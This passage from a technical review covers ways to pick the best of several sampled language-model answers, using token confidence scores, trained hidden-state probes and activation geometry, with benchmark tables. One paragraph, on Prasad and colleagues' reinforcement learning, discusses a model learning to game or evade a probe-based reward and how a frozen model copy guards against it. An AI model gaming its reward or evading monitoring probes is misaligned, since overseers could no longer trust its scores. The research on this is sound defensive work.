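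Keeping only the top tenth is also risky. When responses were ranked by their lowest-confidence window, keeping the top tenth raised peak accuracy in 12 of 20 combinations of model and competition and lowered it in the other eight. The changes ranged from −4.7 to +9.4 points and averaged +1.2. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the most confident responses agree on a wrong answer. Keeping nine tenths was safer but gained only 0.2 points on average.

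### Choosing each reasoning step

A selector can also choose among individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. In *Improving reasoning at inference time via uncertainty minimisation*, Legrand, Kardos and colleagues (2026) sample two, four or eight versions of the next step, append the one with the highest average self-certainty, and repeat for up to 40 steps. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems and on 100 GSM8K problems in English and Danish. The method beat a single greedy pass, even with two candidates per step. With similar token budgets, it matched or beat majority voting in several comparisons.

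Sampling 16 candidates for each of the first three steps and then generating normally captured most of the gain. Legrand and colleagues also found that correct solutions had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones from the earliest steps, and suggest that the model settles on a plan there. However, they pooled the solutions to all the problems, so the early difference could arise because easy problems produce both confident openings and correct answers.

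### Easy questions and right answers

Zhou and colleagues separated these two effects. They gave five models 258 questions from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, and sampled 512 responses per question from each model, 660,480 in all. For every response they computed four scores: top-20 self-certainty, negative entropy, the log-probability of the most likely token, and the logit gap.

They then tested each score in two ways. First, they used within-question AUROC to measure how well it separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Second, they measured how well it separates easy questions from hard ones by comparing pairs of questions and counting how often the question the model answers correctly more often also has the higher average score. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

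| Model | Right vs wrong answer, negative entropy | Right vs wrong answer, logit gap | Easy vs hard question, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.499 | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.502 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.666 | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.482 | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.510 | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Self-certainty performed almost exactly like the logit gap, and the top token's log-probability almost exactly like entropy. All four scores separated questions better than they separated answers, in every combination of model and benchmark. Part of that advantage comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Excluding them lowers the logit gap's average for separating questions from 0.740 to 0.666. That is still above its average of 0.615 for separating answers, but the confidence interval for the difference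 includes zero.

A confidence score helps selection only by separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The previous section showed that with two candidates, the gain from selection is proportional to AUROC minus 0.5. An AUROC of 0.615 therefore gives about 23% of the gain from a perfect score, and GPT-OSS-20B's 0.529 gives about 6%.

Choosing the highest-scoring response from a large pool was less accurate than majority voting. With 256 responses per question, the most self-certain response was correct 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over the same responses. On AIME 2025, the gap was ten percentage points. Offline DeepConf, which kept a tenth of the responses, scored 79.3% with its tail rule and 77.5% with its lowest-window rule.

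The logit gap also separates easy from hard questions earlier in a response than it separates right from wrong answers. Over the first 1,000 tokens, its AUROC was 0.723 for easy against hard questions but 0.500 for right against wrong answers. Over the last 1,000 tokens, the AUROC for answers rose to 0.626, slightly higher than over the full response. The tokens of the final answer alone gave 0.633. Removing them from the last 1,000 barely changed the result, so the signal is not confined to the final answer. For Gemma 4-26B, however, the full response worked better than the last 1,000 tokens.

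This seems to conflict with Legrand and colleagues' gains from early steps. Response length may explain the difference. Their models wrote short solutions, with greedy passes capped at 1,500 tokens, so the first 1,000 tokens could include most of the reasoning. In the long responses that Zhou and colleagues studied, the first 1,000 tokens often contain only the set-up.

### A method that uses both kinds of information

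Zhou and colleagues built a voting method, Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS), around this difference. It samples responses until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has sampled 256 in total. Responses to hard questions tend to have less confident openings, so those questions get more samples. The method then ranks the responses by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens and gives each a vote equal to its rank, with the largest vote going to the most confident. The thresholds, one for each model, come from a separate mathematics competition.

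TACS was right 79.54% of the time, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 17.6% of the tokens. Most of that saving doesn't require a confidence score, because a majority vote improves little beyond a few dozen responses. A majority vote over 32 responses was right 78.27% of the time and used 12.5% of the tokens.

The accuracy gain comes from the ranking by late confidence. On the samples that TACS drew, an unweighted vote scored 78.44%, barely better than the plain vote over 32 responses, and the weighting added 1.10 points. The benefit depended on the model. Compared with the 256-response vote, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4-E4B gained between 0.9 and 2.1 points, while Gemma 4-26B lost half a point and GPT-OSS-20B stayed level. The logit gap is worst at separating right from wrong answers in these last two models.

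### What else the scores measure

Some tokens are easier to predict than others, whether or not the answer is right. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the average logit gap was 14.6 for tokens containing ordinary words, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. Later parts of words also scored higher than first parts. In words split into two tokens, the average rose from 15.1 for the first token to 21.4 for the second, presumably because the first leaves few ways to finish the word.

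A response can therefore score higher because it contains more numbers. If digits make up 10% of one response and 30% of another, and ordinary words make up the rest, these averages give 15.5 for the first and 17.2 for the second, even if both are equally correct.

Leaving such tokens out does not reliably fix the problem. When Zhou and colleagues dropped digits and a small group of unclassified tokens, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers rose by less than 0.01 on average, and it improved in only eight or nine of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, depending on the confidence score. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight raised the AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 for four of the five models.

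Kang and colleagues argue that a model's confidence reflects its reasoning, because an early mistake lowers its confidence in the steps that follow. In their example of two solutions to a quadratic equation, self-certainty stays lower after a wrong first step, even though the later calculations contain no further errors.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested whether confidence scores depend on the logic connecting a response's reasoning steps. They sampled ten responses per question from three models on five reasoning benchmarks, then recomputed the scores after breaking the links between steps. In one test, the model could not see earlier steps while scoring a later one. In others, they shuffled the steps or scored them with a much smaller model. If the scores depended on that logic, selection should have become much less accurate. On average its accuracy changed little,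 although some combinations of model and benchmark lost more. Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure how fluent and familiar each piece of text is.

### Why a confident falsehood passes

The fence puzzle shows how a solution can contain an error that doesn't lower any token's probability. A wrong solution might read "48 ÷ 6 = 8, so the fence has 8 posts." After "48 ÷ 6 =", the token "8" is almost certain, and it is correct. The second "8" is then easy to predict from the first. The solution leaves out the extra post at the end, and a missing step has no tokens whose probability could be low. A correct solution has to include a less routine sentence about that post, so it may score lower.

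The same applies to a false belief that is common in the training data. The model has seen the false version often, so it assigns it a high probability. Every score in this section measures how predictable the text is to the model, so the false version scores well, and sampling more responses will only produce more copies of the same mistake. Deliberate lies are a separate problem, and a later section covers lie detectors based on log-probabilities.

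Asking a model for its confidence after it has answered may not help either. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that this confidence has broadly similar distributions for correct and incorrect answers. Models also gave higher confidence to answers presented as their own than to those presented as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when they were attributed to the user, but as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model.

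### When the least confident solution is best

Predictable text can even be the wrong thing to look for. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, Barnes (2026) studied GPU kernels, the small programs that do a graphics chip's calculations, which must be fast as well as correct. A version of GPT-OSS-120B, further trained on 80 similar tasks, wrote 64 kernels for each task in KernelBench, a benchmark that runs and times each kernel. The selector discarded every kernel that gave wrong results, then chose the one with the lowest log-probability, or equivalently the highest surprisal, from the rest.

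A choice counted as a success if the kernel was faster than the reference program. Choosing the correct kernel with the lowest confidence score succeeded in 80% of cases, compared with 59% for a random correct kernel and 50% for the one with the highest score. Timing the three lowest-scoring kernels and keeping the fastest succeeded every time. Barnes's explanation is that ordinary code is far more common in training data than expert code, so log-probability measures how common an approach is, which is a poor guide to its speed.

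The evidence for the effect is weak. The percentages come from five tasks run twice each, so 80% and 50% are eight and five successes out of ten, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.125). Across all 550 correct kernels, log-probability and speed were almost uncorrelated. When Barnes divided the kernels into four groups by confidence, the second least confident group did best, with 81% of its kernels beating the reference. The reported averages imply that about 47% of the least confident group's kernels did so, close to the 44% for the most confident group. On a wider set of 19 tasks, the least confident kernel beat the most confident one on six of the eight tasks where log-probabilities varied widely, but on only three of the other eleven.

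The method also depends on running the code first. Without that check, the least likely of 64 samples would often be gibberish.

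## Probes that score candidates from hidden states

The confidence scores in the previous section are fixed formulas that need no training. A probe is trained on labelled answers to distinguish the activations behind correct text from those behind incorrect text. This takes more work, but a probe can in principle give a low score to a wrong answer that the model wrote with high confidence.

Besides the training steps described in the first section, the developer has to choose a loss, which is the error measure that training minimises.

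### Sampling and labelling

The training set should contain several answers per question, so that the probe is trained on both right and wrong answers to the same question. Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers per question for SWIFT, and Li and Zhu sampled 64 for the hidden-state reward model (HSRM).

Labelling usually means comparing each final answer with a known one. This is difficult because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 6/5 and 1.2. Li and Zhu first used extraction rules and symbolic checks, then asked a language model to review the solutions these did not accept. The review changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels, nearly all from "wrong" to "right". Without it, training would have lowered the scores of correct answers in unusual formats.

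Saving the hidden states can take a lot of space. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and an embedding layer, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, so each token takes 135,168 numbers, or about 270 kilobytes. For 48,000 answers of 500 tokens each, that comes to about 6.5 terabytes. HSRM uses only one layer at up to 100 positions per answer, so the same number of answers would take at most about 39 gigabytes.

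### Layers, tokens and pooling

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, an early study of which hidden states to probe, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer and at many token positions to predict whether an answer was correct. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes on middle and later layers usually worked best. The signal was strong right after the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut.

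The table shows the AUROC of their probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct for trivia questions, a pronoun-resolution test and mathematics problems.

| Token the probe reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

These figures don't measure how well the probes would select among candidates, because each question contributed only one answer. A probe on the last token of the question cannot tell candidates apart, yet it reaches 0.76 on TriviaQA by separating easy questions from hard ones.

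Orgad and colleagues also had a probe choose among 30 sampled answers. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the chosen answer was right 71% of the time on TriviaQA and 70% on Math, compared with 67% and 57% for a majority vote. The method requires another language model to find the exact answer in each response. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026), which covers 12 models, reports consistent trends whether its probes read the exact answer, the token just before it or the last token of the response.

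The choice of layer seems to matter less. Guo and colleagues could use any single layer to predict, with about 80% accuracy, whether Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics solutions were correct. Using four layers instead of all of them lowered SWIFT's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks only from 74.6% to 74.5%. Li and Zhu got their best results from the upper layers. The last layer was competitive, though not always the best.

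A scorer that reads many tokens must also combine them, which is called pooling. SWIFT learns a weight for each token, while HSRM reads only the ends of reasoning steps.

### Scoring answers one at a time or in pairs

The usual loss is cross-entropy, which treats each candidate separately. For a candidate with score s and label y (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

loss = −y ln σ(s) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(s))

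A ranking loss instead compares a right candidate i with a wrong candidate j for the same question:

loss = ln(1 + exp(s_j − s_i))

Training averages this loss over all such pairs. The loss is 0.05 for a pair in which the right candidate scores 3 points higher, and 3.05 for one in which it scores 3 points lower.

The difference matters because cross-entropy rewards a probe for recognising hard questions. In the earlier example, nine out of ten answers to the easy question are right, and one out of ten to the hard question. A probe that recognises only the difficulty could give every answer to the easy question a probability of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Its cross-entropy would be 0.33, less than half the 0.69 of a probe that always outputs 0.5, but it would be just as useless for choosing between answers to the same question. The ranking loss is 0.69 for both probes because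 they give all answers to the same question equal scores, and it falls only when a probe learns to score right answers above wrong ones.

Li and colleagues found this problem in Q-Probe, the early selector from the first section. Their alternative to cross-entropy follows from how Q-Probe selects. If the softmax rule would pick a program with probability ρ from a group of programs for the same task, the loss is

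loss = −(r − b) ρ

where r is 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and b is the average of r over the training data. Minimising this makes the selector more likely to return a working program.

One study trained linear probes on 464 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark, then used them to choose among 48 programs that Code-LLaMA-7B generated for each test task.

| Method | Tasks solved |
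|---|---|
| One random program | 29% |
| Greedy decoding | 38% |
| Probe trained with cross-entropy | 40% |
| Probe trained with the selection loss | 46% |
| At least one of 48 programs works | 76% |

With more programs to choose from, the cross-entropy probe got slightly worse, while the other probe kept improving. The cross-entropy probe's average score for a task also depended more on how often the model solved that task, as expected if the probe had partly learned how difficult tasks are. Both probes did better than using the whole language model as the judge, which solved 31% of tasks when the model was prompted to judge its own programs and 34% when it was fine-tuned as a reward model.

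Li and Zhu compared training losses for the probe with everything else fixed, using solutions from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On GSM8K, switching from cross-entropy to the ranking loss raised accuracy from 83.9% to 85.9% and within-question AUROC from 0.687 to 0.718. On MATH-500, the AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.620, but accuracy hardly changed. They also tested a third loss that trains the probe to put all the candidates in order, including ranking right answers against each other, which selection doesn't require. Its results were between those of the other two on both benchmarks.

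SWIFT is an exception, because training it to compare answers didn't help. On MATH, Guo and colleagues got an average of 57.5% with cross-entropy and 57.0% with a pairwise loss. This may be because SWIFT had 6,000 training questions, while the probes that gained most from comparing answers had 500 or fewer. When Li and colleagues trained Q-Probe on 7,473 GSM8K problems, its scores with the two losses were also only two points apart (45% and 43%).

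Training with a ranking loss does nothing to make scores comparable across questions, because adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question leaves the loss unchanged. Cross-entropy is therefore the safer choice for a filter, which needs comparable scores.

### SWIFT: learning which tokens count

SWIFT joins the vectors from all layers into one long vector h for each token t, and calculates two numbers from it:

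r_t = w_r · h_t + b_r

g_t = σ(w_g · h_t + b_g)

The reward r_t is the token's evidence that the answer is right or wrong. The gate g_t, between 0 and 1, determines how much that evidence counts. The score of the whole answer is the weighted average

R = Σ g_t r_t / Σ g_t

Suppose the last three tokens of a fence solution are "is", "just" and "9", with rewards of 0.2, −0.1 and 3.0 and gates of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The plain average of the rewards is 1.03, but the gated average is 2.71 because the answer, "9", gets 90% of the weight.

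For Llama-3.1-8B, w_r and w_g have 135,168 numbers each, so SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters, including the two constants. Guo and colleagues trained one SWIFT for each combination of model and dataset, using cross-entropy on R. They compared it with six open reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, and with a version of one of these, Eurus-7B, that they fine-tuned on the same questions and sampled answers. The table shows accuracy when selecting from 64 answers by Llama-3.1-8B.

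| Benchmark | One answer | SWIFT | Best external judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.2% | 62.6% | 53.4% |
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra) | 53.6% | 77.0% | 79.2% |
| Imbue (code comprehension) | 47.6% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 61.2% | 83.2% | 78.6% |

The largest gains over the judges are on MATH and code comprehension, though the margin on MATH depends on the generating model. With Ministral-8B, SWIFT reached 62.8% on MATH and the best judge reached 61.6%.

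Part of SWIFT's advantage comes from its training data, which are this model's own answers to the same kind of question. Comparing SWIFT with the further-trained Eurus-7B controls for that only partly, because Eurus-7B's further training changed a small set of added weights and used pairs of one right and one wrong answer, while SWIFT learned from all eight answers to each question.

SWIFT's main comparison also leaves out majority voting, which requires no training. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues described in the previous section, a majority vote over 64 answers from the same model scored 63.4% on MATH, about the same as SWIFT. The prompts and test questions differed, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, but SWIFT seems most useful where answers cannot be put to a vote.

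Removing the gate lowers SWIFT's accuracy on MATH from 62.6% to 57.6% when it chooses among 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B. In the examples that Guo and colleagues print, the most influential tokens are numbers, mathematical symbols, words such as "answer", and the end-of-turn marker. These are mostly the places where Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal, but SWIFT finds them without a separate extraction step.

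**Reading only the output layer.** Guo and colleagues also trained a version of SWIFT on logits, the raw scores for each vocabulary token that the model converts into probabilities. It scored 55.8% on MATH when choosing among 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Across three models and three pool sizes, it averaged 52.8%, compared with 57.5% for full SWIFT and 52.9% for the best external judge. They intended this version for closed models whose providers share logits, but tested it on open models.

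**Combining SWIFT with a judge.** SWIFT's scores can be combined with a judge's in two ways. One rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 within the pool and averages them. The other ranks the candidates by each score, keeps the worse of each candidate's two ranks, and returns the candidate for which that rank is best. If one candidate ranks 1st with SWIFT and 6th with the judge, and another ranks 3rd and 2nd, the second wins because its worse rank is 3rd rather than 6th. Combining the scores helped on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, probably because the two scorers make different mistakes. It gave no significant gain on MATH, where SWIFT was already much better than the judges.

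### HSRM: reading the ends of steps

HSRM uses one hidden state per reasoning step. It splits a solution at paragraph breaks and similar boundaries, then takes the last layer's vector for the token just before each boundary and for the final token. A two-layer Transformer processes these vectors in sequence, and HSRM averages the results and turns them into one score. HSRM has about 2 million parameters, most of them in the Transformer.

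Li and Zhu trained HSRM with the ranking loss and tested it on pools of eight solutions from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On four mathematics benchmarks, HSRM matched or beat EORM, a text-based scorer with 55 million parameters, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. With three Llama models, it beat EORM in all six comparisons, by 3.1 to 8.1 points.

To find out where the advantage comes from, they changed the input and kept the scorer small, using GSM8K and the smallest Qwen3 model.

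| Input | Accuracy, best of 8 | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the solution | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Step-end states, last layer | 86.3% | 0.714 |
| Step-end states, last four layers | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and step-end states, last four layers | 86.2% | 0.707 |

Hidden states clearly work better than text here, and the final one alone provides most of the benefit. But the text scorer started from random weights and had to learn to process mathematics from solutions to 500 problems, while the hidden states come from a model that had already learned this. The comparison therefore shows that hidden states are a good starting point for a small scorer, not that the text lacks the information. The section after next covers comparisons with stronger text scorers.

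The design of the network on top seems to matter little. A version with 0.4 million parameters that processes each step separately and then averages the results did about as well. Adding training problems helped more. On GSM8K, increasing the number from 25 to 500 raised accuracy from 83.4% to 86.2% and within-question AUROC from 0.612 to 0.716.

HSRM's lead over untrained scores is small. Li and Zhu compared it with simple rules, such as picking the solution with the highest total log-probability, the lowest entropy or the fewest tokens. For each combination of model and benchmark, they used whichever rule did best. HSRM scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in two, with an average lead of 0.6 points. A real system would have to pick its rule in advance, and would probably do worse than the best rule in each comparison because no single rule was best everywhere.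 Even so, the untrained scores are worth trying before a developer trains a probe.

Larger pools didn't help much either. Increasing the pool from 8 to 64 solutions raised HSRM's accuracy by 0 to 1.2 points on GSM8K and MATH-500.

### Models that think before they answer

Reasoning models write a long trace before their answer. Li and Zhu tested whether to score the trace too, using Qwen3 in thinking mode on MATH-500.

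| Model | States read | Accuracy, best of 8 | Within-question AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trace and answer | 82.0% | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Answer only | 83.7% | 0.736 |
| Qwen3-4B | Trace and answer | 86.3% | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 87.0% | 0.884 |

Leaving out the trace improved the ranking for both models. Li and Zhu suggest that a trace contains hypotheses the model later drops and errors it later corrects, so a hidden state from the middle of the trace may reflect a mistake that never reaches the answer. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that confidence based on token probabilities separated right from wrong answers better late in a response than at the start.

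For Qwen3-4B, an increase in AUROC from 0.672 to 0.884 raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. A model that solves most of the problems produces few pools with both right and wrong answers, and better ranking can improve accuracy only in those pools.

### Harder problems

Li and Zhu also trained HSRM on GSM8K or MATH-500 and applied it, without further training, to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. It beat EORM at all four model sizes and came close to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade mathematical steps. This is transfer from easier to harder mathematics, but Orgad and colleagues found that probes often fail to transfer between tasks that need different skills (discussed in a later section).

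When HSRM is trained for each benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter judge performs about as well as HSRM on GSM8K and better on the harder sets, most clearly on AIME. HSRM has about 3,500 times fewer parameters and uses roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation per candidate. This makes it attractive for large volumes of easier questions, while the judge may be worth the extra computation on hard ones.

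Both fall well short of a perfect selector on OlympiadBench. The gap is also large for weaker models on easier problems. With Llama-3.2-1B on MATH-500, 61.4% of pools contained a correct solution, but HSRM selected one for only 30.1% of problems. With Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the figures were 96.0% and 88.3%.

Probes can also score individual steps, so that a system can drop a bad step before building on it. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) scores steps with probes of under 10 million parameters. These probes found wrong steps in mathematics almost as well as the best mathematics judges, and beat those judges on planning and general-knowledge questions.

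### Choosing among 1,000 short answers

Factual questions give a selector less information to use, because the answers are short and contain no reasoning. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied about 1,700 questions on who wrote a book, who someone married, which company made a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A linear probe scored each answer using the hidden state for the question and answer together. The table gives average accuracy over the three models.

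| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampled answer | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Answer with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect selector | 44.3% |

The probe did best of the practical methods, but after 1,000 samples it was only 2.5 points better than greedy decoding. For 56% of questions, every sampled answer was wrong, so no selector could have helped. The probe also missed many correct answers among the samples.

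The 32.0% is not achievable in practice, because the researchers supplied correct answers that the model had not produced. But it shows that the probe would often have chosen the right answer if the model had produced it. In one example, they asked Gemma-2-9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model answered "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58, with a probability of 0.76. It never produced the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, yet the probe scored that answer highest. Gekhman and colleagues interpret such cases as hidden knowledge, facts that the model encodes but does not express. A later section covers objections to this interpretation.

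Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe almost entirely on questions that the model could probably answer. If a developer samples answers to all questions and labels them, most of the right answers come from questions the model can usually answer, and most of the wrong ones come from questions it usually can't. A probe can then get a low loss by detecting which kind of question it has been given, which is the same for every candidate answer to that question. A ranking loss addresses this problem, but they addressed it through the choice of data. They kept only questions on which greedy decoding gave the right answer and used that answer as the positive example. For the negative example, they sampled answers to the same question at a temperature of 2 and took one of the wrong ones.

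They did not test whether ordinary training data would have produced a worse probe. Their positive examples are always greedy answers and their negative ones are high-temperature samples, so the probe could learn to recognise probable answers instead of correct ones. However, it outperformed choosing the most probable answer, which suggests that it learned more than how probable an answer is.

### Grading claims in long answers

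The methods so far need one right-or-wrong label per answer. A long factual text doesn't have one. In the tests by Prasad and colleagues, a typical response from Gemma-3-12B contained more than 60 claims that could be true or false. Their system therefore uses several probes, each with a narrower task:

1. A localisation probe reads each token and marks where a checkable claim starts and ends.
2. A classification probe reads the activations across that claim and estimates the probability that it is false.
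3. If the probability is high enough, the system asks the model in a separate context to keep, retract or correct the claim.
4. A retraction probe or a correction probe, depending on which the model chose, grades the reply.

All four probes use attention to learn how much weight to give each token. The correction probe has the hardest task, because a good correction must identify the error and replace it with something true.

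On held-out data in which Gemini had marked the claims, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94. In the full system, where the localisation probe marks the claims, 85% to 88% of flagged claims were false, but the system caught only 56% to 61% of the false claims. The missed claims never reach the selection step, however many replies the system samples.

For each flagged claim, the system samples N replies and takes a majority vote on whether to keep, retract or correct it. It then returns the reply with the highest probe score among those that took the winning action. Prasad and colleagues compared this with having Gemma grade its own replies from 1 to 10 in text. With 256 replies per claim, selecting by probe score successfully handled nearly 15 percentage points more of the false claims than selecting by Gemma's grades. Results with Gemma's grades improved only slightly as the number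 of replies grew.

The comparison somewhat favours the probes because they were trained on labels from Gemini, which also judged whether replies succeeded, while Gemma was not trained on them. The result shows that probes can be much better than a model's own written grades, but not that they are better than a strong external judge.

The probes were cheap enough to use as the reward in reinforcement learning. Running them for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

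Training a model on a probe's score could make the score useless, because the model might learn to produce activations that score well without improving its answers. To reduce this risk, Prasad and colleagues ran each reply through a frozen copy of the original model and applied the probes to that copy's activations. The model in training could then raise its reward only by changing its text. Its replies improved according to Gemini's grades, mostly in the first 300 of 360 steps.

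Prasad and colleagues then checked whether the probes still worked on the trained model itself. They selected the best of 32 replies twice, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The shares of false claims corrected and retracted were essentially the same, so a service doesn't need to keep the original model running beside the new one. They used only one random seed for this check, and they accept that a model might still learn to evade the probes with more training.

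## Scores from the geometry and statistics of activations

Developers train the probes in the previous section by gradient descent, but a score can also come from simpler arithmetic on the same activations, such as an average, a distance or a count. Some of these scores still require labelled answers, while others need only the candidate pool.

### CLUE: distance from past successes

In *CLUE*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) rank candidates by how closely their hidden states resemble those of earlier correct solutions. The method applies to reasoning models, which write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker. It has four steps:

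1. Record the hidden states of every layer at the opening marker and at the closing marker, and subtract the first from the second. The difference, Δh, has one vector per layer and summarises the whole trace.
2. Average Δh over past correct solutions to get a success centroid, and over past incorrect ones to get a failure centroid.
3. Measure how far each new candidate's Δh lies from the success centroid V.
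4. Return the closest candidate, or take a majority vote among the closest few.

The distance in step 3 is the ordinary straight-line distance, averaged over the L layers:

d = (1/L) Σ ‖Δh_l − V_l‖

Suppose a model has one layer with two numbers per token. Three past successes have Δh of (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 3), so their centroid is (4, 2). Three failures have Δh of (0, 6), (1, 4) and (2, 5), so their centroid is (1, 5). The model now samples three candidates for a new question, each starting from the state (1, 1).

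| Candidate | End state | Δh | Distance to successes | Distance to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 4) | (4, 3) | 1.00 | 3.61 |
| B | (9, 3) | (8, 2) | 4.00 | 7.62 |
| C | (3, 5) | (2, 4) | 2.83 | 1.41 |

CLUE returns A. It ranks C second, even though C is closer to the failure centroid than to the success centroid, and B last, even though B is closer to the success centroid. CLUE uses the failure centroid only when it classifies a single solution as right or wrong by checking which centroid is nearer.

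The candidates share a start state, so subtracting it leaves the differences between them unchanged. The subtraction is meant to remove some of what is specific to the question, so that the candidates can be compared with centroids from other questions.

CLUE needs labelled solutions, even though it involves no training. For each model, Liang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem from older competitions and the MATH dataset, labelled them with a rule-based checker, and kept 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect ones. SWIFT, the trained probe from the previous section, used 48,000 labelled answers per dataset.

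### CLUE against a majority vote

The table gives accuracy with 64 candidates per question.

| Model | Benchmark | Average candidate | Majority of 64 | Closest candidate | Majority of closest 16 | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 45.0% | 56.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 35.0% | 36.7% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | GPQA | 41.9% | 44.4% | 46.5% | 44.4% | 83.8% |
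| Polaris-4B | AIME 2024 | 79.2% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Polaris-4B | AIME 2025 | 75.4% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Polaris-4B | GPQA | 55.2% | 56.6% | 52.5% | 59.6% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2024 | 87.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B | AIME 2025 | 75.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B | GPQA | 54.9% | 61.1% | 56.6% | 62.6% | 94.9% |

The vote among the 16 closest candidates beat the full vote in seven of the nine rows and tied in two. Each AIME has only 30 problems, and most of the wins were by one or two problems. The largest, for Nemotron on AIME 2024, was by four.

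Returning the single closest candidate is less reliable. It beat the full vote in four rows, tied in two and lost in three. On GPQA, Polaris's closest candidate was right less often than its candidates were on average. GPQA asks science questions, whereas the centroids came from math problems.

DeepConf, which uses token probabilities, did about as well as CLUE with DeepSeek-8B. In six comparisons with the two smaller models, it never beat a plain majority vote and did worse in four. Distances may therefore be most useful when a model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

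CLUE is much worse at separating correct solutions from incorrect ones on general questions. On a mixed set covering physics, law, finance and the humanities, with centroids built from the same kind of question, it classified 60.4% of Nemotron's solutions correctly. The two classes contained 1,263 and 2,737 solutions, so always choosing the more common label would have scored 68%.

How a model was trained may also matter. Liang and colleagues found that CLUE barely matched majority voting, or did worse, on two models trained to imitate worked solutions, while it helped on two trained by reinforcement learning. They suggest that reinforcement learning separates correct from incorrect reasoning because it penalises wrong answers, whereas imitation shows a model only good ones. With only four models, other differences between them could also explain the result.

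### Agreement within the pool

Other scores need no labels at all, because they compare the candidates with each other. An early one is EigenScore, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *INSIDE* to detect hallucinations. They sampled ten answers to a question, took each answer's hidden state at its last token in a middle layer, and computed the covariances between these ten vectors. The score is

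EigenScore = (1/K) Σ ln λ_i

where K is the number of answers and the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix (plus a small constant, 0.001), which measure how widely the answers spread. Two identical answers, each with variance 1, give eigenvalues of about 2 and 0.001 and a score of −3.1. Two uncorrelated ones give two eigenvalues of about 1 and a score of about 0. A high score therefore means that the answers disagree, which suggests that the model is guessing.

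EigenScore gives the whole pool one number, so it cannot choose a candidate. A system could use it to decide whether to answer, but better scores exist for that. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 hallucination detectors on four models. On question answering, EigenScore's AUROC was 0.59 to 0.64, against 0.67 to 0.76 for perplexity and 0.74 to 0.81 for a trained probe.

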